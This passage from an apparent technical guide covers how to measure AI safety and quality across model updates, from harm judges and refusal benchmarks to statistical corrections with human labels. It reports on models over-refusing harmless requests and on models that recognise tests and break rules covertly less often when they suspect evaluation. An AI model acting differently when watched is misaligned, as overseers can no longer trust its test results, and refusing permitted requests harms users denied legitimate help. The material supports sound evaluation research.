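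A harm judge uses both the request and the answer to classify whether the answer helps with something dangerous. Some harm judges, such as Llama Guard and WildGuard, are language models fine-tuned for this task, and others are general chat models with a grading prompt. One judge may flag any attempt to comply, while another flags only instructions that would work, so a developer has to check that the judge's definition of harm matches what they want to measure.

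The harm rate is the number of flagged answers divided by the number of answers. Its relation to the true rate depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

If the judge is better than chance and has the same sensitivity and specificity on both versions of a model, the measured rate of harmful outputs changes in the same direction as the true rate, though not necessarily by the same amount. If the judge's sensitivity or specificity differs between the versions, the measured rate can fall while the true rate stays the same or rises.

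### Measuring false refusals

A harm rate doesn't show when a model refuses harmless requests, so these false refusals need a measure of their own. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process or where to buy a can of coke. They added 200 unsafe questions with similar wording, such as how to kill a person, to catch models that answer anything. Two of the researchers labelled each answer as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, which includes answers that refuse and then help anyway. These were the results on the safe questions for models of 2023:

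| Model | Full refusals | Partial refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 without it | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% |

Without the safety prompt, Mistral also answered the most dangerous questions. The prompt reduced its unsafe answers but raised the share of safe questions that it fully or partly refused from 1.6% to 18.8%. A harm score wouldn't measure that increase. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to oversensitivity to particular words.

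Current models do so well on XSTest that it can show little further improvement, though it can still reveal a serious setback. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six recent models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest prompts, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts that look more suspicious.

The same study separates refusals that the model writes from requests that the provider's filter blocks. On a hard set of harmless prompts, the filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Almost three quarters of the apparent false refusals came from the filter. If the provider adjusts the filter between two measurements, the refusal rate changes even though the model is the same.

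Refusals also depend on how the request is framed. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave several models biology research prompts in a standard form and in four other framings. Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of attempts in the standard form and 86.7% in another framing. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 55 of 60 attempts at the benign prompts in the standard form, but there were only 12 of these prompts, each tried five times. A developer should test a model with several framings before and after an update, because the update may change refusals in only some of them.

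An automatic refusal count is a proxy metric. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the opening of each answer with a list of standard refusals and counts any match as a refusal. This method would count an apology followed by a full answer as a refusal, and it can miss a refusal with an unusual opening. By this measure, an unmodified Mistral-7B refused 1.3% of harmless prompts and a safety-trained model refused 1.9%. A change in wording alone could explain such a small difference.

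### When most alarms are false

Welbl and colleagues published an early and clear case of a toxicity score that became less informative as the model improved. They reduced the toxicity of a language model with 1.4 billion parameters by removing web pages with high Perspective scores from the training data, discarding toxic continuations with a second classifier, and steering the model's internal activity while it wrote. With all three methods combined, the probability of toxicity fell from 0.87 to 0.08 after toxic openings and from 0.44 to 0.01 after harmless ones.

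At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations per version. Average toxicity also fell in the human ratings, and versions with lower Perspective scores nearly always had lower human scores, so the automatic scores correctly indicated an overall improvement. But after detoxification, people rated the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 as far less toxic than Perspective did, and the gap grew with stronger detoxification. In the most strongly detoxified versions, most of the texts that Perspective flagged as likely toxic were false positives.

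This can happen even if the classifier is as accurate as before. Suppose it catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Truly toxic | 10.0% | 0.5% |
| Correct alarms | 8.0% | 0.4% |
| False alarms | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Measured rate | 8.9% | 1.4% |
| Share of alarms that are false | 10% | 71% |

The measured rate correctly shows a large improvement, but it can't fall below about 1% unless the model writes fewer of the harmless texts that cause false alarms. Further training against the score would mostly remove those texts.

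In the experiment, the false alarms came disproportionately from texts that mentioned identity groups. Of the continuations that scored above 0.5 after the strictest data filtering, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Filtering also made the model worse at predicting human-written text. The decline was larger for text about women and ethnic minorities than for text about men and European Americans, and larger for African-American English than for White-aligned English. Human raters found little difference in grammar or coherence between the versions of the model, so a check of writing quality would have missed this decline.

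The classifier also gave a misleading comparison between dialects. After filtering, the probability of toxicity was 0.22 for tweet prompts in African-American English and 0.14 for those in White-aligned English. Human raters gave the continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 texts per dialect.

### How accurate current harm judges are

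Published accuracy figures for harm judges vary widely with the sample. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four judges on 100 answers, half of which humans had labeled harmful. WildGuard was right on 93% and Llama Guard 3 on 92%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) also tested four judges, including Llama Guard 3, and found average accuracy barely better than chance.

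Schwinn and colleagues collected answers to 100 harmful requests from four open models, using both direct requests and several methods for getting round refusals. People labelled 6,642 of the answers on a five-point scale. A partial answer with heavy disclaimers already counted as harmful, and so did instructions that wouldn't work, because the labels measured willingness to comply. Only 1,437 answers, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper's text prints 78% for this group, but its own counts rule that out.)

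The main comparison used a subset in which half of the answers were harmful. The paper gives two figures for the judges' average accuracy, 53% and 57%. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the answer. On answers to direct requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the cut-off for calling an answer harmful wouldn't have helped much. On Llama's answers, a judge named JailJudge scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on how the researchers had obtained the answers. Combining judges didn't solve the problem either, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

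These near-chance results may understate how accurate harm judges are in ordinary use, because people labelled only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. That left out nearly all the easy cases. Suppose a model gives 9,000 plain refusals and 1,000 answers that StrongREJECT flags, and half of the flagged answers are harmful. A second judge that clears every refusal and flags the other 1,000 answers is right on 95% of all answers, but on only 50% of the flagged ones. Its measured harm rate is still 10%, when the true rate is 5%.

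The selection also means that the study provides little evidence about missed harm. Nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT had not flagged, and some of those may have been harmful. To estimate how much harm a judge misses, a developer also needs people to read a random sample of unflagged answers.

#### Advice without a clear right answer

Harm judges agree best about blatant cases. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models judge answers to two kinds of request. One kind concerned violence, self-harm and crime. The other asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. These are the results for English answers when the judges decided whether each one was safe:

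| Kind of request | Judges agree | Krippendorff's α |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and crime | 92% | 0.60 |
| Regulated advice and decisions | 74% | −0.04 |

The α was about zero, so the judges' 74% agreement was no better than chance. Chance agreement can be this high when most judges give nearly every answer the same label. If five judges always say "safe" and a sixth always says "unsafe", two thirds of all pairs of verdicts match, although no judge distinguishes one answer from another, and α is about −0.2. Similarly, in the actual data, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe and the other judges mostly called it safe.

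The reason in Haiku's output was that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, so part of the disagreement is about the standard rather than the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash made more obvious errors. It often didn't flag a missing warning, for example when an answer predicted someone's credit score in one confident sentence. In one case, it labeled an English answer safe but labeled the Hindi translation unsafe because the warning was missing.

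Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so their results show how consistent the judges are but not which are right. All the answers came from one model, GPT-4o-mini. Still, a developer whose product gives financial advice can't assume that a judge with good results on violent content will judge that advice well. The judge's prompt should state whether financial advice is acceptable and which warnings it needs.

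### Safety training changes the features that judges read

A model that refuses a dangerous request usually apologises, explains why and offers to help with something else. Safety training makes these responses more common. Automated judges can learn to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety, and comparing their scores with human labels may not reveal this. If most of the safe answers in a labelled set contain an apology and few of the unsafe ones do, a judge that only looks for apologies will agree with people most of the time.

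Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language-model judges from 2023 and 2024 by adding an apology to the start of an answer and leaving the rest unchanged. An altered answer might apologise, say that a chatbot can't respond, and then give the misinformation anyway. The judges compared each answer with its apologetic copy and should have called a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo preferred the copy almost every time.

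The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, where the two answers came from different models. Adding an apology to all of one model's answers raised its win rate for safety by up to 15 percentage points. Nine of the 11 judges shifted by more than two points, eight toward the apologetic answers and one, Command R, against them. The judges agreed with human verdicts 62% to 71% of the time, and those that agreed most weren't consistently the least sensitive to apologies. Rewording answers to make them longer hardly affected safety verdicts. A panel of three judges with partly opposite biases was less sensitive than most single judges, but apologies and the order of the answers still influenced it.

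Tone can matter as much as apology. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite their 100 answers in other styles, and a person confirmed that the rewriting had changed almost none of the correct labels. Bullet points made little difference. Telling the same content as a story had these effects:

| Judge | Harm missed in original style | Harm missed in story style | False alarms in original style | False alarms in story style |
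|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The largest increase, 24 percentage points, comes from 12 of only 50 harmful texts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they show how large the error in a before-and-after difference could be. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful both before and after an update, and the update only makes the model write in a narrative style. With the HarmBench classifier's error rates, the developer would report that harm fell by a third, from 0.88 × 10% + 0.22 × 90% = 28.6% to 0.64 × 10% + 0.14 × 90% = 19.0%.

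Real model updates rarely turn every answer into a story, but they do change how models apologise, hedge and warn. In XSTest, about a fifth of Llama 2's replies to safe questions were partial refusals, which shows that a model can apologise and then answer. If a safety-trained model does this with dangerous questions, the apology may hide the harm in the answer from a judge.

Training can also remove the usual signs of a refusal. To reduce false refusals, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the statement of refusal from the reasons for it in the training examples, and trains some models only on the reasons. If a model learns to decline without saying "I can't", a judge that treats an apology as a sign of safety could rate it as less safe, and a counter that matches standard refusal openings could miss its refusals.

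A developer can test whether opening apologies affect the judge's scores by removing them from both versions' answers and running the judge again. If the difference between the versions shrinks, the apologies were affecting the scores. This test covers only apologies, so the developer still needs labels from people who don't know which version wrote each answer. With those labels, the developer can compare the judge's error rates on the two versions and correct the scores.

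### Safety benchmarks that track general capability

Even a perfectly labelled benchmark may measure something other than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether models score higher on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. This combination explained about 71% of the variance, and they used its value for each model as that model's capability score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark, with the safety scores arranged so that higher always means safer.

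| Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising moral considerations) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench (quality of conversation) | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval (equal treatment of groups) | 0.33 |
| Resisting prompts designed to defeat refusals | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

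About half of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress. For example, an update may improve a model's TruthfulQA score only because the model knows more facts.

The criticism doesn't apply to every harm score. More capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks, and they had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. A lower harm rate on dangerous requests is therefore unlikely to result from greater capability alone. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good.

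Comparing many models is also different from comparing two versions of one. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's stated probabilities, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across language models, so it mostly identified the more accurate models. But Ren and colleagues accept that it may be a fair measure of calibration when researchers apply different calibration methods to a single model. They doubt that researchers will keep to such restrictions once a benchmark becomes popular. A developer can keep to them by reporting capability scores for both versions, because a gain in safety can't be explained by capability if capability didn't change.

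A model that repeats fewer misconceptions misleads fewer users, even if the improvement comes from greater capability. In that case, it would be wrong to credit the safety training or to assume that other risks fell too.

### When a model recognises a test

Relying on a harm score also means assuming that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does with users. Apollo Research and OpenAI questioned this assumption in September 2025, after training models not to break rules covertly. The trained models covertly broke rules less often in tests, but their written reasoning also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. Some of the improvement could therefore disappear when a model sees no sign that it is being tested.

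Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, examined 37 open models. Of these, 24 could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance, but none did so reliably. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, meaning it would rate a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary prompt about 71% of the time. Framing requests as hypothetical reduced outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points. On a benchmark of harmful requests, 21 of 140 comparisons of framings showed a significant effect, and in the most extreme case compliance rose by 30 points.

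Nayan and colleagues conclude that test results overstate how safely models behave in use. Their framing results support this only in part. Hypothetical and real requests differ in how much they resemble a test, but the hypothetical ones may also seem less dangerous. Most of the 140 comparisons showed no significant effect, and about seven would be expected to be significant by chance if the threshold was the usual 5% with no correction for multiple comparisons. However, the most capable commercial models may recognise tests better than the open models they tested.

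A before-and-after comparison can still be accurate when the model recognises tests. If both versions behave better in tests by the same amount, the difference between their harm rates is correct, although both rates are too low. The comparison fails if training makes the new version better at recognising tests or more inclined to act on that recognition, and Nayan and colleagues found that recognition depends largely on training. To check for this, a developer can run both versions on requests taken from real use, without the usual benchmark formatting, and see whether the improvement is about as large as on the benchmark. After release, people can also review a random sample of real conversations, though seriously harmful requests may be too rare there to give a precise rate.

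## Correcting automatic scores with a small human-labelled sample

A few hundred human labels are usually too few to detect a small before-and-after difference. Automatic scores on ten thousand outputs are precise, but they may be precisely wrong. A developer who has both can use the labels to remove the metric's bias, and the automatic scores to reduce the noise in the labels. The procedure has five steps:

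1. Run both versions of the model on the same prompts and score every answer automatically.
2. Pick a random subsample of the prompts and have people judge both versions' answers to them, without knowing which version wrote which answer.
3. On that subsample, estimate how the metric's scores differ from the human verdicts for each version.
4. Use that estimate to correct the difference in automatic scores over all the prompts.
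5. Report the corrected difference with an interval that includes the uncertainty from the human labels.

The subsample has to be random because people who read only flagged answers never see the harm that the judge missed. The developer can still label flagged answers at a higher rate if they weight each label by the inverse of the answer's chance of selection. Suppose a judge flags 400 of 5,000 answers, and people read 200 of the flagged answers and 200 of the other 4,600. Each flagged answer they read counts as 2 answers, and each unflagged one counts as 23. If they find harm in 80 of the flagged answers and 1 of the unflagged ones, the estimated harm rate is (80 × 2 + 1 × 23)/5,000, or about 3.7%.

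### Correcting a harm rate

For a yes-or-no label such as "harmful", the correction follows from the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Rearranging the earlier formula for the measured rate gives

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and the measured harm rate falls from 8% to 6% after an update. The corrected rates are

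before: (0.08 − 0.05)/0.85 = 3.5%

after: (0.06 − 0.05)/0.85 = 1.2%.

The true rate fell by two thirds, but the measured rate fell by only a quarter because most of the flags in both measurements were false alarms, which added almost 5 percentage points to each measured rate.

When harm is rare, the corrected rates depend heavily on the judge's specificity. With a specificity of 0.94 they would be 2.4% and 0%, and with 0.96 they would be 4.7% and 2.3%. A specificity of 0.95 estimated from 200 harmless answers has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the true value could easily be 0.94 or 0.96. Sensitivity is even harder to estimate, because a random sample of 200 answers from the old version would contain only about seven harmful ones. An interval that treats the judge's error rates as exact will therefore be far too narrow.

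Weak judges magnify errors in the measured rate because the correction formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. If this divisor is 0.85, a 1-point error in the measured rate becomes an error of about 1.2 points in the corrected rate. If it is 0.4, the same error becomes 2.5 points.

### When the judge's errors differ between versions

If the judge has the same error rates on both versions, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so it has the right sign but is too small. Schultzberg shows that a slight difference between the judge's error rates on the two versions can reverse the sign.

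In his example, the judge decides whether answers are good, and the update raises the true share of good answers by 2 points. The judge is slightly less likely to recognise a good answer from the new version:

| | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly good answers | 63% | 65% | +2 points |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 87% | −3 points |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Answers the judge passes | 58.55% | 58.30% | −0.25 points |

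If the judge's error rates had been the same for both versions, the measured gain would have been 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 points. The lower sensitivity affects the 65% of the new version's answers that are good, so it reduces that version's score by 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points and turns the gain into a loss.

Scoring more answers automatically doesn't correct the bias. Schultzberg considers a similar update with a true gain of 1.6 points and the same loss of sensitivity. The judge's scores show a decline 58% of the time with 1,000 answers per version, and by the same calculation would show one about 99% of the time with 100,000, because the extra answers reduce the noise that sometimes hid the bias.

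With human labels on both versions' answers, the developer can estimate sensitivity and specificity for each version and correct each version's measured rate separately. But reliably detecting a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 87% takes about 1,800 good answers from each version, which means labelling roughly 2,800 answers per version. With fewer labels, the developer may only be able to show that sensitivity and specificity each differ by no more than 3 points between versions. In the example, where the measured change is −0.25 points, the true change could then be anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

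### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average score directly, so a developer who only wants to know how much better the new version is doesn't need to estimate the judge's separate error rates. The method works for graded scores as well as yes-or-no labels.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply it to comparisons between two systems. For each prompt, let d be the human score of the new answer minus that of the old one, and let f be the same difference in the automatic score. People provide d for L labelled prompts, and f is available for these and for U unlabelled prompts. The estimate is

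corrected difference = (average d on labelled prompts) + λ × (average f on unlabelled prompts − average f on labelled prompts).

The number λ determines how strongly the automatic scores adjust the human result. If λ is 0, the estimate uses human labels alone.

The term in brackets compares the average of f on the labelled prompts with its average on the other prompts. If the metric scores every new answer half a point too high, both averages rise by half a point and the bias cancels out. Because the labelled prompts are a random sample, the two averages are equal in expectation whatever the metric's errors, even if those errors differ between versions, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. The adjustment corrects only for chance differences between the two sets of prompts, when the labelled ones happen to favour one version more than the others do.

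For example, suppose people rate both versions' answers to 200 prompts and a judge scores another 9,800. On the labelled prompts, people put the new version 0.30 points ahead on average and the judge puts it 0.90 ahead. On the unlabelled prompts, the judge puts it 0.80 ahead. The labelled prompts were apparently a little kinder to the new version than the rest. With λ = 0.59, the corrected difference is

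0.30 + 0.59 × (0.80 − 0.90) = 0.24.

Suppose also that both kinds of difference have a standard deviation of 2 and that their correlation is 0.6. The human labels alone would give 0.30 ± 0.28, the judge alone 0.80 ± 0.04, and the combined estimate 0.24 ± 0.22. The judge's interval is the narrowest, but it does not overlap either of the others.

The best λ is Cov(d, f) / [(1 + L/U) Var(f)]. It is about 0 for a metric unrelated to human judgement, so such a metric does almost no harm. A metric that tends to fall when human judgement rises gets a negative λ and can still be useful.

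#### How many labels the automatic scores are worth

With the best λ, the variance of the estimate is

(variance of d / L) × (1 − ρ² × U/(L + U)),

where ρ is the correlation between human and automatic differences on the same prompt. Dividing L by the term in the last brackets gives the number of human-labelled prompts that would be equally precise without any automatic scores. For 200 labelled prompts and 9,800 unlabelled ones, the results are:

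| Correlation of the differences | Equivalent number of labelled prompts |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 219 |
| 0.6 | 309 |
| 0.9 | 970 |

A metric with a correlation of 0.3 adds only as much precision as 19 extra human labels would. Unlimited automatic scoring would barely improve on these figures. At a correlation of 0.6, it would raise the equivalent number of human labels from 309 to 312. A developer who wants a more precise result needs more human labels or a better metric.

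The formula also shows why people should judge both versions on the same prompts. Some prompts are hard for any model, and subtracting one version's score from the other's on each prompt removes much of that variation. In translation data from 2022 to 2024, Gao, Sicilia and Shi found that using different inputs for the two systems would have raised the variance of the combined estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

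#### Comparing the two corrections

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared prediction-powered inference with the sensitivity and specificity correction as ways to estimate a rate. They proved that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples, even with λ fixed at 1. For yes-or-no labels, prediction-powered inference with the best λ has the lowest variance that any standard method can reach from such data.

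Their formulas can be applied to the old version's harm rate of 3.5%, with the same judge as before, 200 human labels and 9,800 automatic verdicts:

| Method | Estimate's 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | ±3.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±3.1 points |
| Human labels alone | ±2.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ±2.1 points |

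Two of the corrections are less precise than ignoring the judge altogether. When harm is this rare, the judge's false alarms vary more from sample to sample than the harm itself does, so a method that relies fully on the judge adds noise. The best λ here is about 0.39. (All four margins are approximate, because 200 answers would contain only about seven harmful ones.)

One advantage of the sensitivity and specificity correction is that its labels can come from data with a different harm rate from the test data. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested this by changing the balance of the labelled sample but not the test data. The correction's average error stayed below 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a method that predicts the correct label from the judge's score was off by up to 0.14. If a developer has to reuse an old labelled set in which harm was more common,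 the correction may be the safer choice, but it still requires the judge's error rates to be the same on the new data.

### Choosing a metric by the labels it saves

When automatic scores far outnumber human labels, the share of human labels that a metric saves is close to ρ². Gao, Sicilia and Shi average this value over all pairs of systems and call the result the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. A ratio of 0.4 means a developer can get the same precision with about 40% fewer human labels.

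A metric can agree with a human ranking of systems and still save few labels if its scores don't show on which prompts the new version did better. On six translation datasets, the saving ratio ranked metrics quite differently from the usual system-level measures, and its rankings were more stable when the researchers used fewer inputs. On one dataset with 35 metrics, 500 of the 595 possible pairs differed significantly under the saving ratio, compared with 338 under the measure that recent translation competitions use.

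The automatic metrics saved few labels in these data. The correlation between differences in human and automatic scores, averaged over all metrics and pairs of systems, was only 0.17 to 0.25, depending on the dataset. A metric with a correlation of 0.25 saves about 6% of the labels. The same metrics had correlations of 0.27 to 0.43 with the human scores of individual systems' outputs. Predicting which of two translations is better, and by how much, is evidently harder than predicting how good one translation is. The averages include some weak and outdated metrics, though, and Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested only translation.

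They also checked how often the 95% intervals contained the actual difference in human scores over each full dataset. GEMBA, a language-model judge, gave narrow intervals when used alone, and these contained the difference only about 30% of the time. After correction with human labels, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human labels alone.

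The usual interval is less reliable with very few labels, because the developer also has to estimate λ and the variances from them. In simulations with 20 labels and no true difference, a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time gave them 7% to 12% of the time. A permutation test kept the rate at about 5%. For this test, the developer centres the automatic differences, picks prompts at random, flips the signs of both the human and automatic differences for those prompts, and recalculates the estimate. Repeating this many times shows how often chance produces an estimate as large as the real one. The test assumes that the differences are symmetrical around their average, and it is slightly less likely to detect a real difference.

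A developer can calculate ρ for several metrics on an existing labelled sample and use the metric with the highest ρ from then on. Using the same 200 labels to choose the metric and to calculate the final estimate would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

#### A limit for judges no better than the model

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), cited by Gao, Sicilia and Shi, conclude in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier: LLM as Judge Won't Beat Twice the Data* that adding the judge is worth less than doubling the number of human labels. In the table above, a judge with a correlation of 0.9 was worth nearly five times as many human labels, but a judge of a frontier model is unlikely to reach that correlation.

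To see why, suppose a judge marks a single model's answers as right or wrong. The model is right on a share a of questions, with a above one half, and the judge's marks are right equally often. The judge is then no more accurate than someone who marks every answer correct. Its marks correlate best with the truth if its only errors are rejections of correct answers, which gives ρ² = 1 − 1/(2a). In that case, with unlimited automatic scoring, the human labels give the same precision as 1/(1 − ρ²) = 2a times as many labels used alone. For a model that is right 80% of the time, 200 labels can be worth at most 320. Even for a nearly perfect model, they can't be worth more than 400.

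Reducing the number of human labels further requires a judge that is clearly more accurate than the model, for instance because it has a reference answer or can run the model's code. The calculation covers one model's accuracy, not the difference between two versions. In the translation data, the metrics did worse on differences than on single outputs, so a judge probably won't reduce the labels needed for a before-and-after comparison by any more.

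### Checking whether a calibration still holds

Prediction-powered inference multiplies the automatic score by a single number. Landesberg and Narayan instead use the labelled sample to learn a curve that converts each judge score into the human score it usually corresponds to. In the simpler version of the method, the converted score can never fall as the judge's score rises. The version they recommend drops that restriction and can also take the answer's length into account, which helps if the judge favours long answers. The estimate for one system is then

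(average converted score over all answers) + (average error of the converted scores on labelled answers).

They calculate the error on each labelled answer with a curve that was fitted without it. Otherwise the errors would look too small.

Their main experiment tested five systems on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The systems were Llama 3.3 70B, a copy of it with a different random seed, the same model with a changed system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version told to give poor and confusing answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5 provided the scores it was supposed to predict. No people scored the answers, so the results show how well a cheap model can stand in for an expensive one.

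When the researchers treated the cheap judge's scores as if they were GPT-5's, none of the 95% intervals contained the right value in 50 repetitions. The uncorrected scores were mostly off in scale. They still put 90.9% of pairs of systems in the right order, compared with 94.4% after calibration. If a judge scores every answer 8 points too high, its intervals for each system's average will all be wrong, but the difference between two systems will be right. The 0% coverage is therefore strong evidence against reporting a judge's average as a human score, but weaker evidence against using the judge to compare two versions of a model.

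A confidence interval for a calibrated score needs to include the uncertainty in the calibration curve. Intervals computed as if the curve were exact contained the right value only 15% to 52% of the time. Resampling the prompts thousands of times and fitting a new curve each time raised this to about 95%.

#### A test for each system

A curve learned on one system's answers may be wrong for another's. Landesberg and Narayan check this by collecting 50 to 200 accurate labels for each new system and testing whether the average error of the converted scores is zero. If it isn't, they recommend learning a new curve for that system or not reporting its average score.

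In one experiment, the calibration from Llama 3.3 70B passed the test for the copy, the changed prompt and the larger model. It failed for the deliberately unhelpful system, whose quality it overestimated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate experiment on programming tasks, GPT-4o mini judged its own code, and the test showed a smaller but significant overestimate of 0.065.

An error of 0.31 is easy to find, but comparing a model before and after an update requires detecting much smaller errors. Suppose the errors on individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 50 labels, the margin of error is 0.055, so the test would miss a bias of 0.05 more than half the time, and many updates change quality by less than 0.05. Passing the test also doesn't rule out errors that cancel in the average, such as overrating medical answers and underrating jokes. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge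 this and suggest testing important groups separately.

For a single update, it is safer to label both versions' answers and correct the difference in their scores directly than to rely on a passed test. The test is more useful for a developer who compares dozens of versions and can't label enough answers from each one.

### Deciding from automatic scores alone

Every correction so far needs new human labels for each update. Schultzberg gives a rule for when a team can do without them and release a change on automatic scores alone. The rule requires trial-level validity, which the team has to measure on its own past changes. It predicts how users respond to a change after release, but a team could use human verdicts as the outcome instead.

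For each past change, the team needs the change in the automatic score, the change in the outcome, and the standard error of both. Noise in these measurements makes the relationship look weaker than it is, so the team first subtracts the average squared standard errors from the observed variances. In Schultzberg's running example, the score changes have an observed variance of 5, of which 1 is noise, and the outcome changes have an observed variance of 0.18, of which 0.09 is noise. The covariance is 0.465 and needs no correction if the two kinds of noise are independent. The squared correlation is

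uncorrected: 0.465² / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24

corrected: 0.465² / (4 × 0.09) = 0.60.

The team then uses the corrected figures to predict the outcome of a new change from its observed score gain, and calculates the risk that the outcome won't improve. Past changes in the example raised the score by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05 points on average, and the new change's score gain has a standard error of 1 point:

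| Observed gain in score | Predicted gain in outcome | Risk of no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.10 points | 33% |
| 2 points | 0.19 points | 19% |
| 3 points | 0.28 points | just under 10% |

If the team accepts a 10% risk, it can release changes that gain at least 2.94 points and drop those that lose at least 3.02 points. The other 80% of changes still need an experiment with users, even though the relationship in this example is much stronger than most teams could expect.

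#### What the rule assumes

The past changes and the new one must be of the same kind. Pooling different kinds is most dangerous when the team doesn't know it is doing so. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, a hidden fifth of the changes followed a weaker relationship than the rest. The corrected correlation was accurate for the mixture, but 26% of the released changes failed to help, although the rule was meant to limit that share to 10%.

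The team also needs many past changes. Schultzberg simulated teams that aimed for a risk of at most 5%. Of those with 100 past changes, 20% got a rule whose risk exceeded this limit, compared with 6% of those with 400. The calculation assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution, though moderate departures from this did little harm in his simulations.

The noise correction requires complete records and independent measurements. If a team only ran experiments on changes that had already passed a check of the automatic score, as the Nubank team did, the correction can subtract too much. In one such case, a true squared correlation of 0.6 appeared as 1. Scoring the same user sessions that supply the outcome causes a similar error, because chance variation then affects both measurements. Subtracting noise also doesn't remove a judge's bias towards one version, so the team still needs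 human labels to check for that.

#### Random audits

Once the rule is in use, the team no longer measures outcomes for changes it releases without an experiment. If developers learn to raise the score without helping users, the team won't see it in its records. Schultzberg therefore recommends still running user tests on a random share of the changes that qualify for release.

He simulated a team that considered 150 changes in each period. Partway through, very large score gains began to make the outcome worse, as in overoptimisation. Without audits, 31% of the released changes failed to help, about three times the promised maximum. The team still ran experiments on middling changes, but these revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulations. Auditing 40% of the qualifying changes revealed it in 96% of simulations, typically three to four periods after it began.

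#### The rule applied to headlines

Schultzberg applied the rule to the 183 headline changes from Upworthy, where GPT-4o-mini rated clarity and the outcome was clicks. At a permitted risk of 10%, a headline would have had to gain 134 points in clarity to qualify. The scale has only 100 points, so no change qualified, and all of them needed an experiment with users under the rule.

Schultzberg also divided the changes into ten types, such as adding or removing a particular feature of the text. Each type had only 9 to 27 changes, and no type showed a reliable relationship between clarity and clicks. He had set aside half of the click data to check whether the released changes helped, but the rule released none, so he did not use that data. The test therefore shows that the rule releases no changes when the score is a poor predictor, but not how often the rule would be right when it does release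 one.

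## Checking that a gain on one metric does not hide a loss on another

An update can improve every score a developer checks and still make the model worse in a way the developer didn't measure. OpenAI has described one such case in detail.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

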